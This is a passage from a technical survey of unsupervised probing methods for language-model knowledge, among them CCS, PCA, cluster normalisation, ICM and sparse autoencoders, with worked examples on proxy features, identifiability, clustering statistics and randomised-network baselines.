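| no | yes | 50 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no | no | 450 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

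The two probes give opposite answers on 100 questions, yet both have zero loss on all of them. A loss computed from labels would penalise B on each of these questions.

Real CCS probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so their loss is always above zero. The second theorem shows that, even among these probes, one that tracks truth need not have a lower loss than one that tracks something else. Given any probe and any list of yes/no answers, we can replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the probe's answer differs from the list. The new probe has the same loss and gives the answers on the list, apart from exact ties at 0.5.

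The replacement leaves both parts of the loss unchanged. The consistency loss equals (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², and the replacement only reverses the sign of the term being squared. The theorem uses the symmetric confidence loss, which is the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and the replacement only reorders these four numbers. For example, a probe with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 gives the answer "yes" with a total loss of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. After the replacement, the outputs are 0.1 and 0.8, so the answer is "no", but the loss is still 0.02. With the original confidence loss, the totals would be 0.05 and 0.02, because that loss is lower when an output is close to 0, regardless of which answer is true.

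### How the choice of a linear probe changes this

Farquhar and colleagues note that their theorems prove such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. This limitation matters because a linear probe scores every text with the same direction, so it can't change its answer to one question while keeping all its other answers the same.

How much linearity rules out depends on the amount of data. The 1,000 questions supply 2,000 activations. If each activation has 4,000 entries, a direction has 4,000 adjustable numbers and only 2,000 scores to fit. Unless the activations have some special pattern, some direction will fit almost any list of answers. With 100,000 questions, almost every list becomes impossible to fit. But B would remain a candidate, because it is a direction in the activations just as A is. Linearity can therefore rule out arbitrary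 labellings, but not the proxies that the model represents linearly, which are the ones to worry about.

If several directions fit, something other than the logic of truth has to decide between them. A simple calculation for PCA shows how small the deciding factor can be. Suppose the difference between the halves of a pair is

a·t·v + b·s·w

where v and w are directions of length one at right angles to each other, t is +1 or −1 according to the true answer, and s is +1 or −1 according to Maria's. The numbers a and b set how prominent each feature is. With a = 1 and b = 1.1, the top principal component is a blend of v and w, and a question's score along it is about 0.66t + 0.82s. On the 900 questions where Maria is right the two terms have the same sign. On the other 100 the larger term wins, so the blend gives Maria's answer to every question. If a and b change places, it gives the true answer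 to every question. A difference of 10% in prominence decides what the direction tracks.

CCS has a similar tendency. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain it by expanding the variance that PCA maximises. Let X and Y be the scores of the two halves of a pair. After normalisation both average zero, so

variance of (X − Y) = average of X² + average of Y² − 2 × average of XY

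The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which the confidence loss rewards. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which the consistency loss rewards. When Schouten and Bloem trained probes on film reviews with the confidence loss alone, the average cosine similarity between the probes and the first principal component of the activations was above 0.5. A value of 1 would mean the same direction, and unrelated directions would be near 0.

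### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether searches find prominent features other than truth in practice. They ran CCS, PCA and k-means on three models: T5-11B, T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions) and the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They used ordinary texts first, then changed the wording and ran the methods again, with 50 random seeds each time.

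In the first experiment, each text about a film review ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. With Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods were then about 50% accurate at telling positive reviews from negative ones. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the texts by the added word, and many CCS runs did so perfectly.

Laurito and colleagues explain how this can happen even though the word is the same in both halves of a pair and might be expected to cancel. Suppose that changing the final label from "negative" to "positive" shifts the activation by e₁ in texts with "Banana" and by e₂ in texts with "Shed". Normalisation subtracts the average shift, (e₁ + e₂)/2. The remaining difference between the halves is (e₁ − e₂)/2 in every Banana pair and −(e₁ − e₂)/2 in every Shed pair, so its sign depends only on the word.

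The result varied by task and model. When the task was to choose a text's topic, the correct answer remained the most prominent division in Chinchilla's activations, and PCA and k-means did well despite the added words. T5-FLAN-XXL was also more resistant to them. With T5-11B, the unsupervised methods did no better than chance on the topic task, although a probe trained with labels solved it. So a model can represent the answer linearly without making it prominent enough for these methods to find.

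The second experiment used a more natural distraction than ending texts in "Banana". Each text gave Alice's opinion of the film, chosen at random, and described her as an expert whose answers everybody copies. Stating her opinion once was enough to redirect the search in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but T5-FLAN-XXL needed several statements. In a plot, Chinchilla's activations formed two main groups, divided by Alice's opinion, and each had subgroups for the review's actual sentiment, so the model still represented the sentiment, but less prominently.

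Farquhar and colleagues caution that "Alice's opinion" may be the wrong name for what the methods found. Each text contains the word "positive" or "negative" twice, once as Alice's view and again as the final label. A feature that records whether the two words match would produce the same results without representing what Alice thinks. The experiment shows that the direction doesn't track sentiment, but not which of the other two features it tracks.

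Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on six smaller models and found a weaker effect. With Mistral-7B, most CCS probes fell to about chance accuracy on sentiment, but only a few tracked Alice's opinion. A probe can therefore stop tracking the target concept without tracking the proxy that the researcher added.

### An opinion that nobody states

In the third experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying example texts by topic. She answered correctly except when the topic was a company, and the prompt included her reason for avoiding that answer, a dislike of capitalism. Farquhar and colleagues then asked for the topic of a new text without giving Alice's answer. Half of the new texts were about companies. The researchers used only the other half to decide which end of each direction meant "correct", since a direction that followed Alice's answers might otherwise have had its sign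 reversed.

With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer about companies but did well on other topics, which is hard to explain as ordinary error. PCA and k-means mostly still gave the correct answer, and so did the methods on T5-FLAN-XXL. With T5-11B, CCS seems to have mainly learned whether a text was about a company.

Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the Chinchilla result on three smaller models. None of their CCS probes on Mistral-7B came close to being consistently wrong about companies, and PCA classified every company question correctly. They suspect that a model of this size does not represent Alice's implied opinion prominently enough. Yet Mistral-7B's own accuracy on company questions fell from 96% to 39% when the examples showed Alice avoiding the right answer. The unsupervised probes therefore gave correct answers while the model often output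 wrong ones, which is what Burns and colleagues hoped for. This is the best evidence for unsupervised search in this group of experiments, although it depends on the correct answer being the more prominent feature.

### Changing the instructions, and comparing two methods

The fourth experiment compared three wordings that a researcher might naturally choose, with nothing planted in the prompts. Farquhar and colleagues used questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. The first wording asked only whether an answer was true, the second added instructions to interpret the question literally and avoid common myths, and the third attributed these instructions to a "Professor Smith". With Chinchilla, accuracy was higher with either set of instructions than without, especially for PCA and k-means, but the other two models showed less systematic differences. Farquhar and colleagues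 argue that such changes should not affect a method that detects knowledge, and that nobody has a principled way to choose the wording.

One could reply that the instructions might change what the model works out about the question, so there is more knowledge to find. Laurito and colleagues report relevant figures for Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements, which they used because they judged too many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous.

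| Method | Plain wording | Literal instructions | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |

The probe trained with labels did equally well with all three wordings. This suggests that the activations contained about as much information about truth each time, and that the instructions mainly made that information more prominent.

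In their fifth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers of CCS and PCA. If two methods with accuracies x and y made mistakes independently, they would agree on a share xy + (1 − x)(1 − y) of the questions, which is 68% when both accuracies are 80%. The actual agreement was higher in every case. They conclude that the consistency condition does little, since PCA doesn't use it, and that future methods based on other ideas may behave similarly. The excess agreement alone is weak evidence for this, because two methods that both tracked truth would also show it if the same questions were hard for both. The conclusion is better supported when the agreement is combined with the finding that planted features misled both methods.

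### Could someone list the truth-like features?

Farquhar and colleagues summarise earlier work that raised parts of this criticism. Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth, and argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a feature is truth. Roger constructed several probes that all had low CCS loss and high accuracy, so the loss does not identify a unique probe even among accurate ones. Emmons pointed out that PCA had performed nearly as well as CCS in the original results.

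Burns replied to this kind of objection by suggesting that a model may contain only a few truth-like features. Researchers could then list them all and work out which one represents the model's knowledge, so the search would only need to produce a short list that includes it.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that only a few features would satisfy the logical constraints. A model benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures, superstitious people and celebrities believe, because this helps it predict text from the internet. Each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent and so would satisfy the constraints. Adding more logical constraints wouldn't rule them out, because a person who believes something usually denies its negation and accepts its obvious consequences.

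Schouten and Bloem's method gives some idea of how listing would work in practice, because it returns a series of directions. The first is the one along which the two halves of a pair have the most strongly opposed scores, and each later one is the best remaining direction at right angles to those before it. Each direction's eigenvalue measures how strongly the scores are opposed. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the pairs probably differ in only one prominent respect. The eigenvalues were more evenly spread on the datasets where CCS was unreliable.

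One of these datasets was COPA, in which the model must choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores on the first direction and saw that it tracked sentiment. For example, when a host served dinner, "His guests went hungry" scored at one end and "His guests were gracious" at the other. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly above the best CCS run.

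In this case the list was short and truth was probably on it, which supports Burns. But Schouten and Bloem used labels to confirm the second direction. Their PCA results show the same difficulty. When they took the activation at the full stop of each statement about a city, the first principal component had an accuracy of 51% and the second had 97%. For Amazon reviews the figures were 53% and 92%, and for numerical comparisons the accurate component was the fourth. Somebody without labels would have the list but couldn't measure accuracy to choose from it. Reading examples can expose a proxy such as sentiment, but a direction that tracks what well-informed people believe would be much harder to recognise as a proxy.

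### Cluster normalisation

Cluster normalisation, a method from Laurito and colleagues, is meant to remove prominent distractions before the search begins. It averages the activations of the two halves of each pair, groups the pairs by these averages with a clustering algorithm, and normalises each group separately. In the simple model of an activation, the truth part is +t·v in one half and −t·v in the other, so it cancels in the average and the clustering cannot divide the pairs by truth. But "Banana" is in both halves, so its effect remains in the average. Once the Banana and Shed pairs are in separate groups, normalisation subtracts e₁ from one group and e₂ from the other, which removes the contrast between them.

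With Mistral-7B the method recovered much of the lost accuracy:

| Planted distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

It usually helped on the other models too, though it worsened the results for Phi-2 when the text gave Alice's opinion. It barely changed the effect of the three wordings on CommonClaim. Laurito and colleagues say that it does not separate a model's knowledge from the knowledge of a character the model simulates. Canavan and colleagues tried it on school mathematics problems where a professor endorsed one of two solutions at random, and found no appreciable improvement.

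These experiments planted distractions that were unrelated to the truth. In the running example, Maria's answer usually matches the truth, so normalisation removes part of the truth too, and the closer the match, the more it removes. Suppose the clustering works perfectly and puts the 500 questions where Maria says "yes" into one group. The true answer is "yes" for 450 of them, so t averages 0.8 in this group. Normalisation removes Maria's answer completely, but it also changes the truth part from +1 to 0.2 for those 450 questions and from −1 to −1.8 for the other 50. The sign is still right every time, so a search could now find A, but the variance of the truth part has fallen from 1 to 0.36. If Maria were right 99% of the time, it would fall to about 0.04, and some other feature would probably be more prominent.

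Cluster normalisation also can't remove a proxy that appears only as a difference between the two answers. In COPA, one answer is often pleasant and the other unpleasant. Averaging the pair cancels this difference, just as it cancels the difference in truth, so the clustering can't detect it.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use CCS. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements that models make up, includes it with the original loss and uses labels only to choose the sign. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) builds on CCS and states that the probe's output can be interpreted as "the model's internal estimate of the truth", an interpretation that the theorems do not support.

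A newer approach works with the model's outputs instead of its activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model. It gives each set a score:

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

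The model assigns each label a probability given all the other labelled examples, so the first term is high when the labels are easy to predict from one another. The second counts violations of simple rules, such as labelling two different answers to the same problem "true". The constant α sets the balance between them. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the model's most probable label, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, so that it can recover from early mistakes.

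ICM scored 77% on checking mathematics solutions, compared with 67% for CCS, and 91% on TruthfulQA, compared with 63%. Both ICM scores were within about one point of those obtained by training on correct labels. ICM also scored 80% at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, while human annotators scored 60%.

Wen and colleagues accept that many prominent features satisfy logical consistency, and they offer mutual predictability as the solution. Mutual predictability does exclude arbitrary labellings, since a model can't predict random labels from one another, but it may not exclude a good proxy. If the labels in the running example all follow Maria, a model can learn the rule from a few examples and apply it to every question by copying. If the labels follow the truth, the model needs to know the answers. Suppose it gives each label a probability of 0.99 in the first case and 0.9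 in the second. Neither set of labels contains a contradiction, but the sums of natural log probabilities are about −10 and −105, so Maria's labels score far better.

Wen and colleagues found a case where ICM fails. They made pairs of poems in which only one poem in each pair mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem does not involve the sun. They conclude that the method can only elicit concepts already salient to the model, and say people must still check that the model interprets its instructions as intended.

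Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, looked for the source of ICM's success. They found that simple methods such as bootstrapping, which feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples, performed nearly as well as training on small sets of correct labels. They had trouble reproducing ICM. On a dataset of assistant replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Some of its success on TruthfulQA may have come from a leak, because the consistency rule there used information about which answers shared the same correct label. They also built a probe based on mutual predictability, which did about as well as CCS. A wide gap between two groups is a form of prominence, and the researchers explain that mutual predictability rewards such a gap when used for a probe, as the confidence loss does.

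Shrivastava and colleagues warned that such methods might fail where people consistently hold some salient but false belief. Several of them then tested harder cases with Canavan, using Llama 3.1 8B. They tried CCS, PCA, bootstrapping, combinations of many probes, and probes trained on labels for an easier task. When a professor endorsed a random solution to each mathematics problem, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points when a random solution had unusual punctuation, and less than two when its tense was changed. These results fit the idea that more prominent features disrupt the methods more.

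Canavan and colleagues planted no feature in their tests on political statements, which were labelled for factual correctness and for political leaning. The two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers of every method except some combinations of PCA probes matched the statement's political leaning better than its correctness. They did not run ICM, but they did run bootstrapping, which earlier work had found to produce labels of similar accuracy, and it failed in the same way as the probes. On present evidence, the newer methods are better at extracting a concept that is already prominent, but that concept may still not be the intended one.

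### Identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available observations could determine it uniquely. If someone weighs two objects only together, for example, neither object's weight is identifiable. Measuring the total more precisely doesn't change this, but also weighing one of them alone makes both weights identifiable.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many claims about the insides of neural networks suffer from non-identifiability, meaning that different explanations fit the evidence equally well. It distinguishes this from estimation error, such as variation between samples and random seeds, which better statistical practice can reduce. Probes are usually underspecified, so many different probes fit the same data. The paper recommends restricting which explanations are admissible for probes, and asking richer questions when using methods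 that intervene on the model. Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to an earlier finding in machine learning that methods apparently cannot recover the separate factors behind a dataset without some supervision.

The CCS loss does not distinguish A from B, because both have zero loss and would still have zero loss with more questions of the same kind. A search may reliably return one of them because it is more prominent, but that result reflects the activations and the search method. It would be evidence that the direction tracks truth only if there were a reason to expect truth to be the most prominent feature.

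A few labels would be enough to distinguish A from B in this example. They differ on one question in ten, so 29 correctly labelled questions chosen at random have about a 95% chance of including at least one on which B is wrong. But this depends on Maria making some of her mistakes on questions that people can label. If she were wrong only about questions that nobody can check, A and B would agree on every labelled question, however many there were.

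## Whether the structure exceeds what chance or an untrained network would give

A clustering algorithm returns clusters whatever data it receives. Suppose the scores of 1,000 texts follow a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and no gap anywhere. With two clusters, k-means will cut them near the middle. The upper half will average about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8, and the scores within each half will have a standard deviation of about 0.6. A t-test, the usual check on whether two groups have different averages, divides the difference of 1.6 by its standard error:

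t = 1.6/(0.6 × √(2/500)) ≈ 42

Researchers normally treat a t above 2 as significant. This one is far above 2, but only because k-means put the high scores in one group and the low scores in the other. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022), which uses a similar example, calls this mistake "double dipping" because researchers use the same data to form the hypothesis and to test it.

In *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, Chen and Witten (2022) measured the problem on 2,000 simulated datasets, each with 100 points from a single cloud with no real clusters. They split each dataset into three clusters and tested whether the clusters had different averages. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Few p-values should have been small here, but the ordinary test gave far too many small ones.

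Finding the clusters in half the points and testing them on the other half does not make the test fair. As Chen and Witten explain, the analyst still assigns the new points to clusters by their positions, so the new groups differ for the same reason as the old ones. Similarly, if texts that score high and low on a direction have different activations in a new sample, this is not evidence of two kinds of text. A fair test compares the groups on something that the scores did not use, such as the true answers.

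Chen and Witten correct the test by comparing the observed difference only with differences that would have produced the same clusters. In one of their examples, the centres of two clusters were 4.37 apart, and k-means would have returned the same clusters at any distance above 3.59. The corrected p-value is the probability of a distance of at least 4.37, given that it exceeds 3.59. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends the approach to one measurement at a time. The correction for k-means assumes that every measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with the same known spread. The entries of an activation are unlikely to meet this assumption.

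### Measuring how separate the groups are

An internal index rates a clustering using only the data and the clusters. A common one is the silhouette, which compares how tight a cluster is with how far it lies from the others, as Trauwaert, Rousseeuw and Kaufman describe in *Some Silhouette-Based Graphics for Clustering Interpretation*. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

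silhouette = (b − a)/(the larger of a and b)

The value lies between −1 and 1, and researchers usually report the average over all points. Suppose six texts have the scores 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, and k-means puts the first three in one cluster and the last three in another. For the text that scores 2, a = 1.5 and b = 9, so its silhouette is (9 − 1.5)/9 = 0.83. If the scores are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 instead, b falls to 2 and the silhouette falls to 0.25.

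| Lower cluster | Upper cluster | Silhouettes in the lower cluster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 10, 11, 12 | 0.86, 0.90, 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.63, 0.67, 0.25 | 0.51 |

By a common rule of thumb, an average above 0.7 indicates strong clusters, and an average above 0.5 indicates reasonable ones. The evenly spaced scores meet the lower threshold even though there is no gap between the clusters. With many evenly spaced scores, the average would be about 0.63.

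A fixed bar doesn't work because even data without clusters can have a high silhouette. The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie introduced in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set* (2001), instead compares the data with a null model, a reference case known to have no clusters. Let W(k) be the sum of squared distances from each point to the centre of its cluster when there are k clusters. The researcher generates N reference datasets, usually spread evenly over the range of the real data, clusters each one in the same way, and calculates

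Gap(k) = average of log W(k) over the reference datasets − log W(k) for the real data

W always falls as k rises, but it should fall faster in the real data than in the reference data until k reaches the true number of clusters. The rule is to choose the smallest k for which Gap(k) > Gap(k + 1) − s, where s is the standard deviation of the reference values for k + 1 clusters, multiplied by √(1 + 1/N).

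If a large set of scores on one direction is evenly spread, cutting it in half divides W by 4. The gap is therefore larger for two clusters than for one only if splitting the real scores into two clusters divides W by more than 4.

| Scores | W(1)/W(2) | Gap(2) − Gap(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 4 | 0 |
| One bell curve | 2.75 | −0.37 |
| Two equal bell curves, centres 6 standard deviations apart | 10 | +0.92 |

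The statistic correctly indicates one cluster for the single bell curve, where the t-test was badly wrong. Tibshirani and colleagues found in simulations that the statistic usually outperformed earlier methods.

The gap statistic still has weaknesses that matter for activations. In *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011) simulated two clusters whose centres were 5 standard deviations apart. The statistic found both when one cluster was four times as large as the other, but only one when it was eight times as large. It could fail in the same way on a set of texts in which one in twenty is deceptive. In data with 100 dimensions, the gap kept rising with the number of clusters, so the rule never gave an answer, and activations usually have at least 1,000 dimensions. The statistic can also be wrong on real data. In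 *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era*, a thesis by Utro (2011), the gap curve for a leukaemia dataset with three known classes peaked first at one cluster and next at four.

For the comparison, the researcher also has to generate random activations and run the whole search for a direction on them. When activations have more entries than there are texts, a direction can fit almost any division of the texts, so the search can return scores with a silhouette close to 1 even from random numbers. Clustering random scores would not reveal this, because the separation comes from the search.

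### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis, they found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions. These results arose by chance, because the researchers had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests.

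*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, an early language model, after setting all its weights to random values. The paper describes running 300 sentences from film reviews through this untrained network and averaging each layer's activations over the words in each sentence. Several principal components of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Among 200 unrelated components, about ten should pass this threshold by chance, and the paper notes that correcting for multiple tests would remove such results.

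A probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests may not remove this result, because an untrained network's activations still contain information about the text. Even with random weights, a review containing "terrible" gives a different activation from one containing "wonderful". The probe can detect this difference although the network has never learned what either word means.

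### The randomisation test

The paper recommends comparing a result with the same analysis of randomised networks to find out whether the result depends on what the model learned.

1. Choose a statistic, such as the probe's accuracy, and calculate it for the trained model.
2. Make N randomised versions of the model.
3. Run the entire method again on each version and calculate the same statistic.
4. Count the versions that do at least as well as the trained model, and calculate

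p = (1 + that count)/(N + 1)

If 3 of 100 randomised versions match or beat the trained model, p = 4/101 ≈ 0.04. Both the 4 and the 101 include the trained model's own result. If training made no difference, that result would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, apart from ties. With N randomised versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), which is 0.048 for N = 20 and 0.0099 for N = 100.

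Every choice made for the trained model has to be repeated for the randomised ones. Burns and colleagues used labels to decide which end of a direction meant "true". Choosing the end this way raises the average accuracy of a probe that guesses at random on 1,000 questions from 50% to about 51.3%. Choosing the best layer has a larger effect. If 24 layers gave independent random guesses on 100 questions, and labels decided which end meant "true" for each layer, the best layer would typically reach about 61%.

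*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports this test on three tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each. Probes for film-review sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT. None did significantly better than probes on the random networks, though those at later layers came closer. When the task was to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes at the middle layers beat those on the random networks.

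The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the language model Pythia-160m. This time the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations higher than the randomised ones. This is good evidence that the layers had learned something about geography, but also that much of the information the probe used was already in the embeddings.

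The test measures how much the trained model adds, so a layer that fails it may still contain the information. The paper makes this point about parts of speech, which a probe can largely read from the embeddings.

### Choosing the comparison

Random weights are only one possible null model. The alternatives below, most of which the paper lists, are suited to different questions.

| Comparison | What the researcher does | Question |
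|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Reassigns the true answers to the texts at random | Does the score match the answers better than chance? |
| Random probe | Replaces the direction with an arbitrary one | Would most directions do as well? |
| Control task | Gives each word an arbitrary label and fits a probe to it | Could the probe have memorised its labels? |
| Reinitialised network | Sets all the weights to random values | Did training the model matter? |
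| Reinitialised blocks | Randomises some layers and keeps the rest, including the embeddings | Did those layers contribute? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Uses a copy of the model saved earlier in training | Was the structure there before the model learned the relevant skill? |
| Rotated activations | Turns the whole space of activations | Do particular entries of the activation matter? |

In a control task, each word keeps the same arbitrary label wherever it appears, so a probe can only do well by memorising the labels. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech, that is weak evidence that the activations represent grammar if it also scores 95% on the control task, and much better evidence if it scores 60%. Control tasks matter less for an unsupervised search, which has no labels to memorise, but they still matter for the supervised probes that researchers use as a ceiling.

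Shuffling the labels tests less here than it does with supervised probes. A search that never uses labels returns the same direction after the shuffle, so the test shows only whether the match between the direction's scores and the answers could be due to chance.

Rotation cannot test a linear probe at all. If Q is a rotation, w a direction and x an activation, then

(Qw)·(Qx) = w·x

so every probe on the original activations has a counterpart on the rotated ones with identical scores. PCA and k-means find these counterparts, because rotation preserves distances. All N rotated versions would tie with the original, which gives p = (1 + N)/(N + 1) = 1 however good the direction is. Rotation is useful for testing a claim about particular coordinates, for example that the 300th entry of the activation tracks truth by itself.

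### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

SAEs appear to offer separate evidence, because many of their features have simple descriptions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these descriptions depend on the language model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of randomised copy. One kind had the weights from before training, and the other two had random weights scaled to match the trained ones, with or without the trained embeddings. As a control, they also replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with random noise.

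Another language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words activated the feature. The AUROC of these judgements was similar for trained and randomised models, especially the larger ones, while the control's AUROC was near chance.

The likely reason is that a feature can be easy to describe without being interesting. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has zero entropy. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers as features came to respond to more varied words. It stayed lower in the randomised models, so many of their features probably responded to something like the word *bank*, which is easy to describe accurately and to test. High entropy doesn't prove that a feature tracks an abstract concept either,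 because the noise control had it too. They conclude that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found learned computations, but they don't conclude that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in randomised ones.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. One version fixed the SAE's feature directions at random values. Another let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The features of this second version scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. Accuracy with the single best feature for a concept was 0.69, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs.

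These baselines are less random than they sound. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length in new directions, so it can learn a lot. An SAE with completely fixed directions explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE. But in one setting, even the fixed version matched ordinary SAEs at picking out concepts, with both scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the number of features, which was 73,728 in their main experiments. With that many features, some will correlate with almost any concept.

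Another test of SAEs used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE could therefore rebuild activations well but have no feature for a rare concept such as deception.

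### Choosing among thousands of features

Testing 32,768 features separately at p < 0.05 would produce about 1,640 false positives if none of them were related to the concept. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. A randomisation test would then need more than 650,000 randomised versions to reach a small enough p-value.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected features. The method uses knockoffs, artificial copies of the features. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but they add no information about the labels to what the originals provide.

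Enkhbayar fits a classifier to the originals and the knockoffs together, and gives each feature the score

W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

(This W is unrelated to the one in the gap statistic.) For an irrelevant feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive, since nothing distinguishes it from its copy. The number of features with W below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones have W above t. The method selects every feature with W of at least t, using the smallest t for which

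(1 + number with W ≤ −t)/(number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept.

The experiment used Pythia-70M, 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and q = 0.1. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activity from an SAE with 32,768 features, and the method selected 129 of them as related to sentiment. By the formula, at most 11 features can have had equally large negative scores, since (1 + 11)/129 = 0.093 and a twelfth would have raised the ratio above 0.1.

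Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features examined carry information about sentiment and the rest do not. The test doesn't establish the second claim, because a feature that carries such information can fail by duplicating another. The guarantee of at most 10% false discoveries holds on average over repetitions, so the share among these 129 could be higher. The guarantee also assumes that the knockoffs imitate the features properly, but Enkhbayar built them from a normal distribution, whereas most SAE features are zero most of the time and otherwise positive. The filter may also have removed rare but relevant features. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the sentences used to fit it.

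### How a proxy fares

Direction B from the running example, which tracks Maria's answer, easily passes the test with shuffled labels. Its scores match the true answers on 90% of the 1,000 questions. After a shuffle, they would match on 50% on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The 90% match is 25 standard deviations above that average, so the p-value would be 1/(N + 1) for any practical N. Rejecting chance as an explanation is correct, because Maria's answer is in the activations and correlates with the truth.

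An untrained network could be a harder comparison for B. Maria's answer is a word in the text, and the network's activations might preserve it well enough for a supervised probe to recover. That probe would reach about 90% even though the network has learned no facts, so B would only match this baseline, while A's 100% would still exceed it. The comparison can expose only proxies that are visible in the wording. If the model had to infer what Maria would think, a probe on an untrained network could not recover the answer, and B would easily beat it.

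Knockoffs could also separate the two directions if both were candidate features. Once the classifier has A, B adds no information about the true answer, so in principle the method would select A and leave out B. If the SAE had found only B, the method would select B, because B would then be the best available evidence about the truth.

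## Whether the same direction comes back: stability across samples and seeds

If repeating a search gives a different direction each time, there is little point in naming any of them. Researchers therefore repeat the search after changing something that should not affect the result, such as the sample of texts or the random seed, which sets where the search starts. Statisticians test clusterings the same way, often to choose the number of clusters, and have worked out how much a stable result proves.

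### Measuring the disagreement

The procedure that von Luxburg (2010) reviews in *Clustering stability* has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the data, for example by drawing random subsamples or adding noise.
2. Run the same method on each copy.
3. Match up the results, because cluster 1 in one run may be cluster 2 in another.
4. Calculate how much each pair of results disagrees, and average over the pairs.

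This average is the instability score. A common measure of disagreement is the minimal matching distance, the share of points that two clusterings label differently once the labels of one have been swapped to make that share as small as possible:

d(C, C′) = minimum over relabellings π of (number of points where C differs from π(C′))/n

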